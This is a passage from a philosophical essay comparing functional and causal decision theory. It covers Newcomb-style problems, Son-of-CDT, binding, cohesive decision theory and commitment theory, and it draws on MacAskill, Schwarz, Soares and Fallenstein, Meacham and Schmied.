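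Bentham's Bulldog describes a case in which the agent has no uncertainty left. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He wakes you only if he expects you to do it. Judged before the simulation, cutting off the leg is the better policy unless keeping it is worth more than about 99.9% of the value of waking up. An FDT agent therefore cuts it off. Bentham's Bulldog objects that after thirty years you are already awake, and cutting off your leg can't make that any more likely.

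He also says "for no benefit" of another case, Bomb, in which following FDT means burning to death. Some defenders of FDT have told him that the phrase is loaded there, because you are better off if your decision algorithm is disposed to make that choice. He replies that when you act, you are certain how the world is and know that the act will bring you no benefit. The leg case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker in the city, where many people think the agent should pay. But you lose much more in the leg case, and you don't owe anyone a leg. So the case vividly supports premise 4, but it doesn't give a defender who already thinks the hitchhiker should pay a new kind of reason to change her mind.

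The conclusion covers only forecasts that predictors have already made, since CDT itself can recommend a change of procedure before a forecast.

### The best rule to have and the best act to perform

Premise 5 is about acts, while the case for FDT is mostly about rules and procedures. MacAskill uses chess to explain the difference in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A player wins by checkmating her opponent's king, but she would play badly if she thought about nothing else. She will do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early.

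Moral philosophers similarly distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for deciding what to do. For an act utilitarian, the right acts are those that produce the most wellbeing. But someone who wants to produce wellbeing may do better by following rules such as "almost never lie" than by calculating. Some people would produce less wellbeing after learning that utilitarianism was true, perhaps because they would seem to treat others as means to an end. If CDT is a criterion of rightness for acts, it can be correct even if agents who use it to make decisions do badly.

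Some theories judge acts indirectly. The philosopher Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism assesses sets of rules by their results, and acts by whether they conform to the best set, so a right act need not have the best results. MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are usually doing something similar, looking for the procedure that would earn an agent the most over its lifetime and counting an act as right if it conforms to that procedure. CDT assesses acts directly, so he finds it odd that Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with FDT as if the two were rivals.

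MacAskill proposes applying CDT separately to anything we might want to assess, a view he calls global CDT. The right act is the one with the highest causal expected utility, and the same goes for dispositions, rules, motives and characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates. Being that sort of person has better consequences if you will face many such dilemmas, if other people offer you chances to cooperate only when you have cooperated before, or if they can tell what you are like. Cooperating is then an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition. MacAskill says that this isn't "rational irrationality", since no single thing is both rational and irrational.

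Global CDT describes the late learner's position well. One-boxing was the better disposition to have on Tuesday, but taking both boxes is the better act on Thursday, when the agent can no longer change its disposition in time for the predictor to notice. An agent cannot satisfy both assessments, however, because someone with the better disposition will perform the worse act.

Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, argues that anyone who accepts global CDT has already accepted much of FDT. We can assess, among other things, the output of an algorithm for given inputs. If changing that output would change both the agent's act and the predictor's simulation, the best output is the one FDT recommends. He says that distinguishing procedures, policies and acts clarifies the argument for FDT without blocking it, because he thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should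 prescribe the best acts.

He is right that a list of things to assess doesn't settle which assessment an agent should act on. Premise 1 gives this agent some reason to prefer the assessment of acts, because by Thursday its act is the only thing on the list that it can still causally affect. But that is a causal reason, and Demski doesn't accept that only causal effects count.

Other defenders deny that there are two assessments to reconcile. Bentham's Bulldog, posting as omnizoid, had earlier debated this with Heighn in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. Heighn holds that "What type of agent do I want to be?" and "What decision should I make?" are the same question, because you can do something only by having a decision procedure that does it, and having such a procedure makes you the type of agent who does it.

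That is true of any one moment, but the predictor rewards the type of agent you seemed to be on Tuesday. An agent who takes both boxes on Thursday may have looked like a one-boxer on Tuesday, but only if the predictor can make mistakes. A commenter on Schwarz's post argues that it is pointless to compare how agents would do in a situation that can't arise. Schwarz replies that he means predictors who are sometimes wrong, so the situations he compares are rare but possible.

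Bentham's Bulldog thinks defenders of FDT have changed the subject. In his view, a decision theory is about which decisions are wise, while which dispositions are desirable and how to program an AI are interesting but separate questions. Schwarz similarly distinguishes someone who has to choose from an engineer who wants to build an agent that will get the most utility over its lifetime.

According to Schwarz, FDT doesn't quite answer the engineer's question either. Suppose having children would make you miserable, but you would much rather be miserable than not exist. You have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, so an FDT agent in your position has children and is miserable. Your own disposition could not have influenced your father, and an engineer designing you would have no reason to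 make you follow FDT. Heighn calls the case unfair because it penalises people for following FDT. Omnizoid answers that you could follow CDT and stay happily childless.

Part of the dispute is over which theory should be called "rational". One commenter on omnizoid's post asks for an explanation of the dispute that avoids the word. Another suggests asking instead what the most useful thing to do in this situation is, and then which decision algorithm is most useful in general and what it would recommend here. The July 2026 post *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of academic decision theorists' lack of interest in FDT to a "semantic disagreement" over what the project of decision theory is.

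This explains why the two camps so often misunderstand each other, but they still disagree about what to do. The agent on Thursday can take one box or two, and asking which rule is best to have in advance leads to a different choice than asking which act is best for the agent's own future. A defender of FDT who says that the agent *should* take one box is contradicting the causal theorist's advice to take two.

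### Changing what an agent wants

An engineer might still want to build agents that blackmailers leave alone and that cooperate with their twins. Schwarz suggests keeping CDT and changing what the agents want.

His version of the twin prisoner's dilemma uses prison sentences. If both twins stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses because this shortens her own sentence whatever her twin does. But suppose she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own, so that she wants to minimise the total number of years that the two of them serve:

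| | Twin stays silent | Twin confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years | 10 years |
| Confess | 10 years | 10 years |

Staying silent is now never worse than confessing and sometimes better, so a CDT agent with these desires can stay silent without any theory about how her choice is connected to her twin's.

Pride can do the same for the victim of blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000 once the program is running. A CDT agent will refuse if she values not giving in at more than $999,000. A blackmailer who can predict this has no reason to start the program.

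Schwarz offers this partly to explain why natural selection need not have favoured people who chose as FDT recommends, even though situations like these probably came up often in our ancestors' lives. Selection could have achieved much the same result by giving people concern for others and a vengeful streak. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. That agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but this doesn't worry Schwarz, because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

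Giving an agent desires such as pride is less precise than giving her FDT. A proud agent also refuses to pay when the blackmailer makes the same demand of everyone without predicting anything, and so she loses $999,000 more than if she had paid. An FDT agent pays in that case because the demand doesn't depend on her answer. But Schwarz's engineer needs only ordinary causal reasoning and doesn't have to work out which events depend on an algorithm's output.

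None of this helps the agent in the argument. It would have needed the pride before the blackmailer made her prediction. Once the demand has arrived, becoming proud would only make it lose $999,000 that it now wants to keep. An agent that cares about its twin's welfare for its own sake no longer satisfies premise 1. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime in a world like ours by following FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's advice right in the cases where he finds that advice insane.

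### If the predictor foresaw the change of mind

A defender of FDT can reply that the predictor was also forecasting how the agent would react to learning about FDT. If the agent predictably decides that it is too late to benefit from FDT and takes both boxes, it will probably find the opaque box empty. So it can't count on looking like a one-boxer until the forecast is made and then using the argument for causal reasoning to justify taking both boxes.

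But the reply applies only if the predictor allowed for Wednesday's reading. Suppose instead that she modelled the agent as it was on Tuesday, when it reasoned causally and had never heard of FDT. The chance that the opaque box is full is then 1%. If the agent has since adopted FDT and takes one box, it can expect $10,000, against $11,000 for taking both. An FDT agent that knew how she had made her forecast would also take both boxes, because she did not model the procedure it now uses. The two theories recommend different choices only if there is some chance that she foresaw the change. By FDT's calculation, a chance of about 0.1% that she did is enough to favour taking one box.

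Suppose she did foresee it. The defender still accepts premise 3, since the forecast is over and the agent can't alter it, but denies premise 4, that following FDT can only reduce the agent's utility. In the defender's calculation, the forecast varies with the output of the agent's procedure, so an output of "take both boxes" costs $979,000, as in the advance calculation.

An agent with purely future-directed self-interest could accept this calculation when the opaque box is shut. If the million is there, the agent will receive it in the future and so wants it. Premise 1 describes what the agent wants, but not how it should compare its options. An EDT agent with the same desires takes one box. So in the standard version of Newcomb's problem, future-directed self-interest alone doesn't support causal reasoning. The critic also has to defend holding the forecast fixed, which the two sides already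 disagreed about.

FDT is harder to defend when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the agent can see the million. Agents who reason as it does may usually be paid less, but this one hasn't been, and taking the other $1,000 won't make the million disappear. If it sees an empty box, it has already been paid less, and leaving the $1,000 won't make up the loss. Being an agent who leaves the $1,000 raises its average payoff over all the situations it might have been in, but it now knows which one it is in and doesn't care how it would have done in the others. Telling it that predictable switchers usually find the box empty only restates the claim about which rule is best to have in advance.

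Heighn gives a different version of this reply in a debate with omnizoid about a predictor who creates only people she expects to cut off their own legs. Heighn says your decision procedure also makes this decision in the predictor's head, while she considers whether to create you. Omnizoid answers that you make decisions only after you exist, and by then you can't fail to exist. Both can be right, because Heighn is describing subjunctive dependence and omnizoid is pointing out that this dependence can't change anything for the person who now has to decide.

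A more literal version of Heighn's reply does deny premise 3. If the predictor forecasts your choice by simulating you, you may be the simulation, in which case she has not finished her forecast and your choice will cause it in the ordinary way. Bentham's Bulldog objects that he is conscious and that we can stipulate that the simulation is not. This objection is weak, because if you could recognise that difference and act on it, the simulation would predict your choice poorly. He also objects that a self-interested simulation would care about itself and not about the person outside who collects the money. This objection is better, and it holds for any agent whose self-interest doesn't extend to its copies.

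A LessWrong contributor, dxu, made a related reply to Schwarz, arguing that if you refuse to pay the blackmailer, you are very probably a merely hypothetical version of yourself, since the blackmailer would hardly ever have approached you in reality. Schwarz responds that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He understands the thought behind the reply but sees no argument that it bears on rational choice. For someone who has already received the demand and cares only about her own future, dxu's reply is again about how rarely people like her end up in her position.

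### CDT's advice to give up CDT

Defenders of FDT also object that CDT itself tells agents to stop using it for later problems if they can. Yudkowsky and Soares make this complaint, and Demski repeats it in his comments on MacAskill's critique. Relying on CDT when choosing between the boxes may then seem strange.

This reply doesn't deny any of the premises. A CDT agent has a reason to change its procedure when the change can influence a forecast, but the agent in the argument faces a forecast that it can no longer influence. Strictly, a CDT agent that changed its procedure would adopt Son-of-CDT, which differs from FDT in how it treats forecasts made before the change.

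A defender of FDT who wants to turn CDT's advice into an objection to CDT needs an extra principle, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares add about binding: if it is rational to adopt a rule, it is rational to do whatever the rule later requires. Many causal theorists are more confident that it is irrational to do something you know will make things worse for you. Parfit's hitchhiker shows that the two principles conflict. If the driver can detect the agent's rule, it is rational in the desert to adopt a rule of paying. Once in the city, the agent loses $1,000 by paying and gains nothing. Anyone who holds that it is irrational to make things worse for yourself must therefore reject the principle about rules. This involves no contradiction, since a person might sensibly take a pill that will make her act irrationally tomorrow if someone pays her enough to take it today.

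Defenders of FDT can fairly say that their view is more unified, since the agent who plans and the agent who acts never disagree. But an agent that cares only about its own future gains nothing, when the time comes to act, from agreeing with the plan it would have made earlier. In an online discussion of the paper *FDT in an evolutionary environment*, one commenter describes FDT as retroactive precommitment, in which some of an agent's possible future selves give something up so that others can have more. If the agent finds that it is one of the selves that must give something up, under premise 1 it has no reason to do so.

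An exchange about Bomb in the comments on MacAskill's critique comes close to conceding this. One commenter says that a selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to FDT's choice before seeing her situation, so her reluctance now shows only that she failed to make a useful commitment. Another, who knows updateless decision theory better than FDT, replies that she could accept this and still say that it is rational to save herself, since she made no such commitment and has selfish values. He isn't sure how to answer her unless someone can show that her values are mistaken, and the first commenter agrees that saving herself would be rational. Showing that her values are mistaken would be an argument against being the kind of agent that premise 1 describes, but it would not show that such an agent should follow FDT.

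## The rule a causal agent would adopt for its future choices

The argument for causal reasoning applies to forecasts that predictors have already made. A CDT agent that expects to meet more predictors can still influence what they will find when they study it, so it has a reason to rewrite its own decision rule if it can. The blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* predicts that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built to use CDT would soon modify itself to stop using it.

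But such an agent would install a rule other than FDT. The rule would take one box if the agent's change of rule caused the forecast, and both boxes otherwise. It is called Son-of-CDT, the name for whatever rule a CDT agent would install in itself or a successor if it could.

### Why the agent keeps neither CDT nor FDT

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Events happen in this order:

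1. The agent may rewrite its decision rule.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. The original and the copy may each rewrite their own rule.
4. They play.

At stage 1, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate. Its copy will inherit the new rule, so the rewrite causes both players to cooperate, and the agent gets 2 instead of 1. If the agent reaches stage 3 still using CDT, the copy already exists, and nothing the agent does to itself will change it. Cooperating then gets the agent 1 less than defecting, whatever the copy does, so the agent keeps its rule and defects, and the copy does the same.

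The agent has the same goals at both stages, but it can influence fewer things at stage 3. At stage 1 it can foresee that its later self will make choices that it now judges to be worse, so it acts to prevent them. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time t will adopt the rule of always doing what would have been best, judged by its causal effects as of t. An agent with this rule does well in problems that begin after t but still does badly in problems that began earlier.

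After the agent adopted it, FDT would also make the agent cooperate with any copies made from then on and take one box whenever the prediction was made from then on. The CDT agent rejects FDT because it would also make the agent leave $1,000 behind when the prediction was made before the switch. Adopting FDT can't cause an earlier prediction to be more favourable, so by CDT's reasoning the agent would lose the $1,000 and gain nothing.

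### Twenty predictions and two scans

Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's problem 20 times, with the usual sums and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. The predictor scans the agent and bases ten of her predictions on that scan. The agent then has one chance to change its rule. Afterwards, the predictor scans it again and bases the other ten predictions on the new scan. When the agent chooses, it knows which scan the predictor used for each pair of boxes.

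Suppose also that the first scan showed her how the agent would change its rule, so that her 99% accuracy applies to what the agent eventually does. Without this assumption, an FDT agent would take both boxes in the first ten problems too.

At the moment of the change, the first ten opaque boxes have some total expected contents, F, which the agent can no longer affect. A CDT agent therefore uses the same F for every rule it considers:

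| Rule installed | Ten problems from the first scan | Ten problems from the second scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CDT | F + $10,000 | $110,000 | F + $120,000 |
| FDT | F | $9,900,000 | F + $9,900,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | F + $10,000 | $9,900,000 | F + $9,910,000 |

Son-of-CDT beats plain CDT by $9,790,000 and FDT by $10,000. Switching from plain CDT to FDT would give an agent nearly all of the benefit, but on this calculation Son-of-CDT's extra $10,000 comes with no disadvantage.

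The ranking of the rules changes if we judge them before either scan. A plan to take one box is then worth $990,000 in each problem, and a plan to take both is worth $11,000. An agent that will adopt FDT expects 20 × $990,000 = $19,800,000. An agent that will adopt Son-of-CDT expects 10 × $11,000 + 10 × $990,000 = $10,010,000, and an agent that will keep plain CDT expects 20 × $11,000 = $220,000.

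FDT leads Son-of-CDT by $9,790,000 here because F now depends on which rule the agent will install. The predictor usually foresees that rule, so F is $9,900,000 for an agent that will install FDT and $100,000 for one that will install Son-of-CDT. If a CDT agent could have changed its rule before the first scan, it would have installed one that takes a single box all 20 times. After that scan, it installs Son-of-CDT instead, and it is usually right to think that the first ten boxes are empty.

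The two calculations describe the same agent and predictor, and differ only in whether they hold F fixed. The two sides disagreed about Thursday's boxes for the same reason.

### Causes and dates

Son-of-CDT treats a forecast according to whether the change affected it, not when the forecast was made. "FDT for forecasts made after the change, CDT for forecasts made before it" is often a fair approximation, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose the predictor keeps the first scan and uses it to make a new forecast a month after the change. The change has had no effect on this forecast, so a Son-of-CDT agent takes both boxes.

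*Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the same division. A Son-of-CDT agent takes one box if the predictor examined the agent itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the CDT agent that wrote it and inferred what its successor would be like. The two forecasts might be equally accurate or even identical, but installing the rule can influence only the first.

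A forecast can also depend only partly on the change. Suppose the predictor will use the new scan with probability r and the old one otherwise. Installing a one-boxing rule then raises the chance of a full box by 0.98 × r. This increase is worth r × $980,000 and the rule costs $1,000, so a CDT agent installs the rule for such cases whenever r is above about 0.1%.

It also isn't enough for two agents to become alike after one of them adopts the new rule. Someone might adopt Son-of-CDT on her 20th birthday and spend the following summer with friends, until they all think about voting in much the same way. An FDT agent in her place might treat her friends' votes as depending on the same procedure as its own. But unless her new rule has influenced her friends, their votes aren't effects of her adopting it, and a CDT agent would have had no reason to adopt a rule that treats their votes as depending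 on hers.

Any further programs that a Son-of-CDT agent writes will inherit this division. According to Arbital, they will all care about whether a predictor's knowledge of them is an effect of the original change. The agent has no reason to change the division, since doing so can't influence the older forecasts either.

Which rule counts as Son-of-CDT depends on which problems the agent expects to face. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon tries to detect what you would do in the original Newcomb's problem. She puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original problem, and nothing if she thinks you would take one. Everybody should take both of the demon's boxes, but people disposed to one-box in the original problem leave with $1,000, while people disposed to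 two-box leave with $1,001,000.

If the demon is right 99% of the time, being a one-boxer costs an agent $980,000 on average in the demon's problem and gains it $979,000 in Newcomb's. So a CDT agent that expects to face one of the two should make itself a one-boxer only if it thinks Newcomb's problem is at least about as likely. Schwarz considers them equally far-fetched. One of his commenters replies that vengeful demons are rare, whereas people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, which has the structure of Newcomb's problem. An agent that chooses a rule by its effects has to allow for any problem it expects to face, including those that Yudkowsky and Soares would call unfair, such as the demon's.

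### Retroactive blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to argue that Son-of-CDT is not good enough. An honest researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system. She has also made a virus that will cost her and the system $150 million each unless the system pays her $100 million. She is risk-averse, so she will release the virus only if she is confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this. After she obtains its code but before she decides, it can rewrite itself. She knows this and allows for it in her prediction.

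The system would do best if it were the kind that rewrites itself to refuse, because the researcher could deduce this from its original code and would leave the virus alone. But a system that starts out with CDT doesn't rewrite itself. It reasons that she is working out what a copy of its original code would do, and that rewriting itself has no effect on the copy. If the copy commits itself to refusing, there will be no virus, and the system's own choice won't matter. If the copy doesn't, the virus will arrive, and the system would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. On this reasoning, rewriting itself never helps and may cost $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if the system is certain the copy would make no commitment, it would pay $49 million to stop someone from rewriting it to refuse.

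The system would reason the same way if it could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained the code. She relies on the *original* code, which the system has had since it first existed, so no later rewriting can affect what that code implies. A CDT agent would therefore give in to her under any rule it would switch to.

Choosing among policies doesn't help either. Soares and Fallenstein consider a version of CDT that picks the best full plan before considering any observations. This agent refuses ordinary blackmail, because its policy of refusing causes the blackmailer to leave it alone. It still pays the researcher who has the original code, because it judges plans by their causal effects, and its plan has no effect on the copy.

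The result depends on the researcher's ignoring any news that the system has rewritten itself. If she checked the system again before releasing the virus, and held back when she found that it had committed itself to refusing, then rewriting itself would cause her to hold back, and a CDT agent would readily do it. But she doesn't check, so the example shows that a causal agent won't come to adopt FDT just because it has time and the power to improve itself. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that programmers can't leave the choice of decision theory to the system they are building.

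Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT, unlike CDT, is stable, at least in fair problems and "so far as we know". An FDT agent holding a blackmail letter does not want to become a CDT agent just long enough to pay. It assumes that if its procedure made such switches, blackmailers would have foreseen this and sent it more letters.

### A defect, or all that a causal agent should want

A causal theorist can reply that Son-of-CDT is by definition the best rule that the agent could have installed. If an agent's code affects the world only through the acts it produces, the best code chooses acts for their effects. If the code has other effects, for instance because predictors read it, the best code also depends on who reads it and what they will do. A CDT agent can take this into account when it writes its successor. So anyone who wants the best causal results can build a CDT agent and let it make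 whatever replacement it judges best. The successor's poor results on old scans are not a fair objection to it, because no change of rule could have improved them by then.

This works for an agent that already exists, but less well as advice to someone about to build one, because the builder acts before the agent does. In the two-scan example, a builder who finishes her work before the first scan can cause the predictor to find an agent that takes one box all 20 times. If she builds a CDT agent and lets it correct itself between the scans, she expects to lose $9,790,000. Similarly, if a researcher is likely to steal the original code, the builder can make sure it is the code of an agent that refuses. She can justify both choices by causal reasoning. "Build a causal agent and let it improve itself" is therefore good advice only if the agent can change before anyone studies it closely.

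Critics also find Son-of-CDT opaque. To know what a CDT agent will end up doing, you have to work out what it will turn itself into and then what that new agent will do. This matters to anyone who has to predict or check such an agent. The complaint is weaker as an argument against trusting the agent, because anyone who trusts an agent's decisions in general has the same reason to trust its decision to replace itself. Another complaint is that the rule has little appeal apart from being what a CDT agent would choose.

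Another objection is that Son-of-CDT gives up the principle that made CDT attractive, that an agent shouldn't knowingly make things worse for itself. A Son-of-CDT agent breaks this principle whenever it leaves $1,000 beside a box that it can see is full, if installing the rule affected the forecast. If the agent will break the principle for new forecasts, it seems arbitrary to keep it for old ones. The causal theorist, who never called the later act rational, can reply that the rule treats the two differently because installing it could affect only new forecasts. This will seem arbitrary only to someone who wants one standard to cover both the installation and the later acts.

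Another dispute is about bargaining. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer is a CDT agent and knows the responder will refuse anything below $9.99. It will offer $9.99, because it prefers one cent to nothing. The agent might want to install a rule against offering so much, but it won't if the responder chose her demand by studying the agent's earlier code, because the new rule can't change that demand. Its successors will then go on offering $9.99.

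Defenders of Son-of-CDT doubt that a responder could single out such successors. Causal reasoners have long influenced the creation of almost everyone and everything, so exploiting all their descendants would mean exploiting nearly everybody. Penalising an agent for its ancestry is also unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard. These are good replies to a responder who chooses targets by ancestry, but they don't answer one who has the predecessor's code and correctly predicts from it that this particular successor will give in, since she responds only to behaviour. How much that matters depends on whether anyone has such code.

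Creating a successor is closely related to being updateless. An agent with little computing power now may expect to have much more later. It can decide today which program its later self should run, and so how that self should respond to the results of calculations that nobody has done yet. The agent is then both creating a successor and choosing a policy before learning those results. It still needs some way to compare programs with its limited computing power. If it compares them by their causal effects, the successor will treat old forecasts as Son-of-CDT does.

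### Agents that cannot bind themselves

All of this assumes that the agent can change its own rule. A person who reasons causally and can't change her rule will take both boxes all 20 times, even though she can work out that a different rule would be worth $9,790,000 more to her. Both scans will show that she is going to take both boxes.

Resolve won't necessarily help a causal agent. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) distinguishes two senses of "binding". In the first, an agent that can bind itself has extra acts available, each of which leads directly to the outcome of a whole course of action. In the second, the agent has the resolve to carry out whatever it plans. This resolve gains nothing for an agent that follows CDT at every step. Such an agent would carry out a plan that agrees with CDT anyway, and carrying out a plan that conflicts with CDT would mean no longer following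 CDT.

Being unable to bind itself can leave an agent worse off even when there is no predictor. In a case that Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes every piece and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number of pieces.

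Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with standard decision theory here, since rational agents who can't bind themselves are simply open to exploitation in some situations. Meacham disagrees, because an agent who can bind itself faces a different decision problem, with more options, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. He accepts that a theory couldn't be faulted if no rule could do better without binding, but agents do better under some rules, which have them act as though they had bound themselves. He adds that even a CDT agent that can bind itself loses when the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born.

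David Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with people whom she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier bases this on the principle, quoted in *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018), that a disposition for making decisions is rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other. Under Edward McClennen's "resolute choice", an agent who has adopted a good plan carries it out, even at a point where abandoning it would be better for her.

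Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, doesn't require any earlier plan. He starts from comprehensive strategies. Such a strategy assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face, where a problem consists of the agent's current probabilities, its utilities and the acts available. The value of a comprehensive strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here w is a way the world might be, iu(w) is the utility the agent initially gave w, and ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that the agent follows CS. The supposition can be causal or evidential, so the theory has a causal and an evidential version. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that this strategy assigns to its present problem. Meacham says the agent in effect does what it would have bound itself to do if it could have.

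| View | What the agent acts on | Must the agent have done something earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | The disposition with the best expected results | It must have acquired the disposition |
| McClennen | A plan it has adopted | It must have adopted the plan |
| Meacham | The strategy that was best by its initial probabilities | No |

If an agent learns of all this between the two scans, resolute choice gives it a reason to take one box in the last ten problems, provided it makes a plan before the second scan. It had no plan before the first scan, so resolute choice gives it no such reason in the first ten. A cohesive agent takes one box in all 20, since it would have bound itself to do so at the outset. Even the causal version of cohesive decision theory has this result, provided that both scans come after the agent's starting point. The causal version moves the dividing line from the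 day the agent changed its rule back to the beginning of its life. The agent still can't affect a forecast made before it existed, which is also why Soares and Fallenstein's policy-choosing causal agent pays the researcher who has its original code.

Meacham admits that it isn't obvious what an agent's "initial" probabilities are. Using the first ones it happened to have seems arbitrary, so he prefers the probabilities it ought to have if it had no evidence. He also reports a common complaint that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current probabilities rather than its initial ones. He replies that this assumes standard decision theory defines what is reasonable, which is the point in dispute. That reply is fair, but an agent that cares only about its own future can still object, without appealing to what is reasonable, that the strategy's benefits may lie in possibilities it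 now knows it isn't in.

Meacham's cohesive decision theory also has trouble with weakness of will. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but knows that he will probably drink if he goes. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the theory recommends going, even though he expects to drink. An agent that could bind itself to its strategy would not have this problem.

Schwarz is willing to grant that an ideally rational agent would have the power to bind itself, but he denies that such an agent ever rationally decides to take one box. Once bound, it makes no decision when it reaches the boxes and merely carries out the plan like an automaton. Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham each make the stronger claim that the later act is itself rational. An unbound agent would need that claim to justify leaving the $1,000.

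### Commitment theory

Elias Schmied accepts that the later act is irrational and recommends committing to it anyway. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), he suggests that writers on LessWrong have been studying how we should force our future selves to be irrational. He calls this commitment theory, to distinguish it from decision theory, which is about which choices are rational.

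Causal theorists accept that you should commit yourself to refusing a blackmailer before he predicts your answer. Schmied generalises this. Since you don't know which predictors you will meet, he argues, you should commit yourself now to always doing whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. He calls this the "great commitment" and says that a person who makes it has become, for all practical purposes, an FDT agent. He thinks people can do it, because brains can affect their own future states. For example, someone who tells herself at night to get up early may get up because of it, even though she doesn't feel like it in the morning. He regards it as an empirical question whether anyone's commitment would hold in a case like Bomb, where following FDT means burning to death.

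Wei Dai, whose 2009 post led to updateless decision theory, objects in the comments that Schmied concedes too much. He thinks the meaning of "rational" matters more than making the recommendations palatable. In his view, nobody should concede that we must force our future selves to be irrational until we have ruled out a more elegant account, on which we do what is rational at all times. Schmied replies that commitment theory isn't the view he personally prefers, and that he offers it to get people to agree on smaller claims first. He also suggests that rationality might have two parts, one about how to compare options and one about whether to act as you would have committed yourself to act. Dai worries that although more people would accept the ideas at first, there would be more confusion later.

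Dai's objection matters to someone who wants a single theory of rational choice. A causal agent doesn't want that from commitment theory and has no reason to mind being called irrational later. It needs to know whether the commitment is worth making, and Schmied says that it is, as a tautology. That is true of only part of the commitment. It is good, almost by definition, to make whatever commitments are good to make *now*. But the great commitment also covers whatever it *would have been* good to commit to earlier, including acts that respond to forecasts already made. In the two-scan example, this extra part costs $10,000 by the agent's own estimate when it makes the change. A causal agent that makes only the tautologically good commitment becomes a Son-of-CDT agent, not an FDT agent.

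Schmied acknowledges the gap but says that people face "basically no Son-of-CDT issue". He argues that nobody has been predicting people's earlier selves accurately enough for the gap to matter. To make a difference, a forecaster would have had to foresee whether a person would make the great commitment or adopt FDT proper, which is hard to imagine because the two are so similar.

Old friends and parents forecast how people will behave, often years ahead, without knowing any decision theory. A friend who lent you money long ago may have been a good judge of whether you would repay it. But if you would repay out of gratitude or honesty, you will do so under either rule. The rules differ here only if your repaying depends on which one you have adopted since the loan, and a friend judging your general character could hardly have foreseen that. If she couldn't, her forecast doesn't depend on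 the procedure you now use, and an FDT agent would treat it much as a Son-of-CDT agent does. So Schmied is probably right about ordinary forecasts of people's behavior.

The chance of foresight at which the two rules start to differ depends on the stakes. With Newcomb's usual sums, they differ once that chance passes about 0.1%, as they did for the agent that read about FDT on Wednesday. Few human relationships offer a prize a thousand times larger than the temptation, so the chance would usually have to be much higher in those cases.

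The claim doesn't carry over to software, because someone can keep an old version of a program, run it, and see what it would turn itself into, as in the case of the researcher with the virus. Schmied limits his claim to people, though he thinks it probably also holds for almost all agents when they realise they should make the commitment. That is doubtful for agents whose original code other people have stored.

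Another limit, unrelated to forecasts, concerns cooperation with distant strangers who reason as we do. Schmied at first made an exception for this case, on the idea that in a large enough universe, your own choice is evidence about what they will choose. He withdrew the exception when a commenter pressed him, because the case looked to him like the twin prisoner's dilemma. He now says such cases depend on how an agent compares its options, not on whether it honours earlier commitments, so an EDT agent can handle them without any commitment. Another commenter replied that ignoring much of what one has learned could still change what this kind of cooperation requires, and Schmied agreed.

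So a causal agent that makes this commitment still doesn't always choose as an FDT agent would. A woman's commitment has no effect on the mind of a twin who already thinks as she does. An FDT agent cooperates with such a twin, but a woman who made her commitment for causal reasons alone defects, even if nobody has ever tried to predict what she would do.

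## Which theory earns more when choices are predicted

Defenders of FDT say it is the most profitable rule to have in advance. Critics say an agent who cares only about its own future does best by reasoning causally once the predictions have been made. Both claims are about earnings, so we can check them by adding up what agents get, but the totals depend on which agents we compare and what we hold fixed.

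### An evolving population

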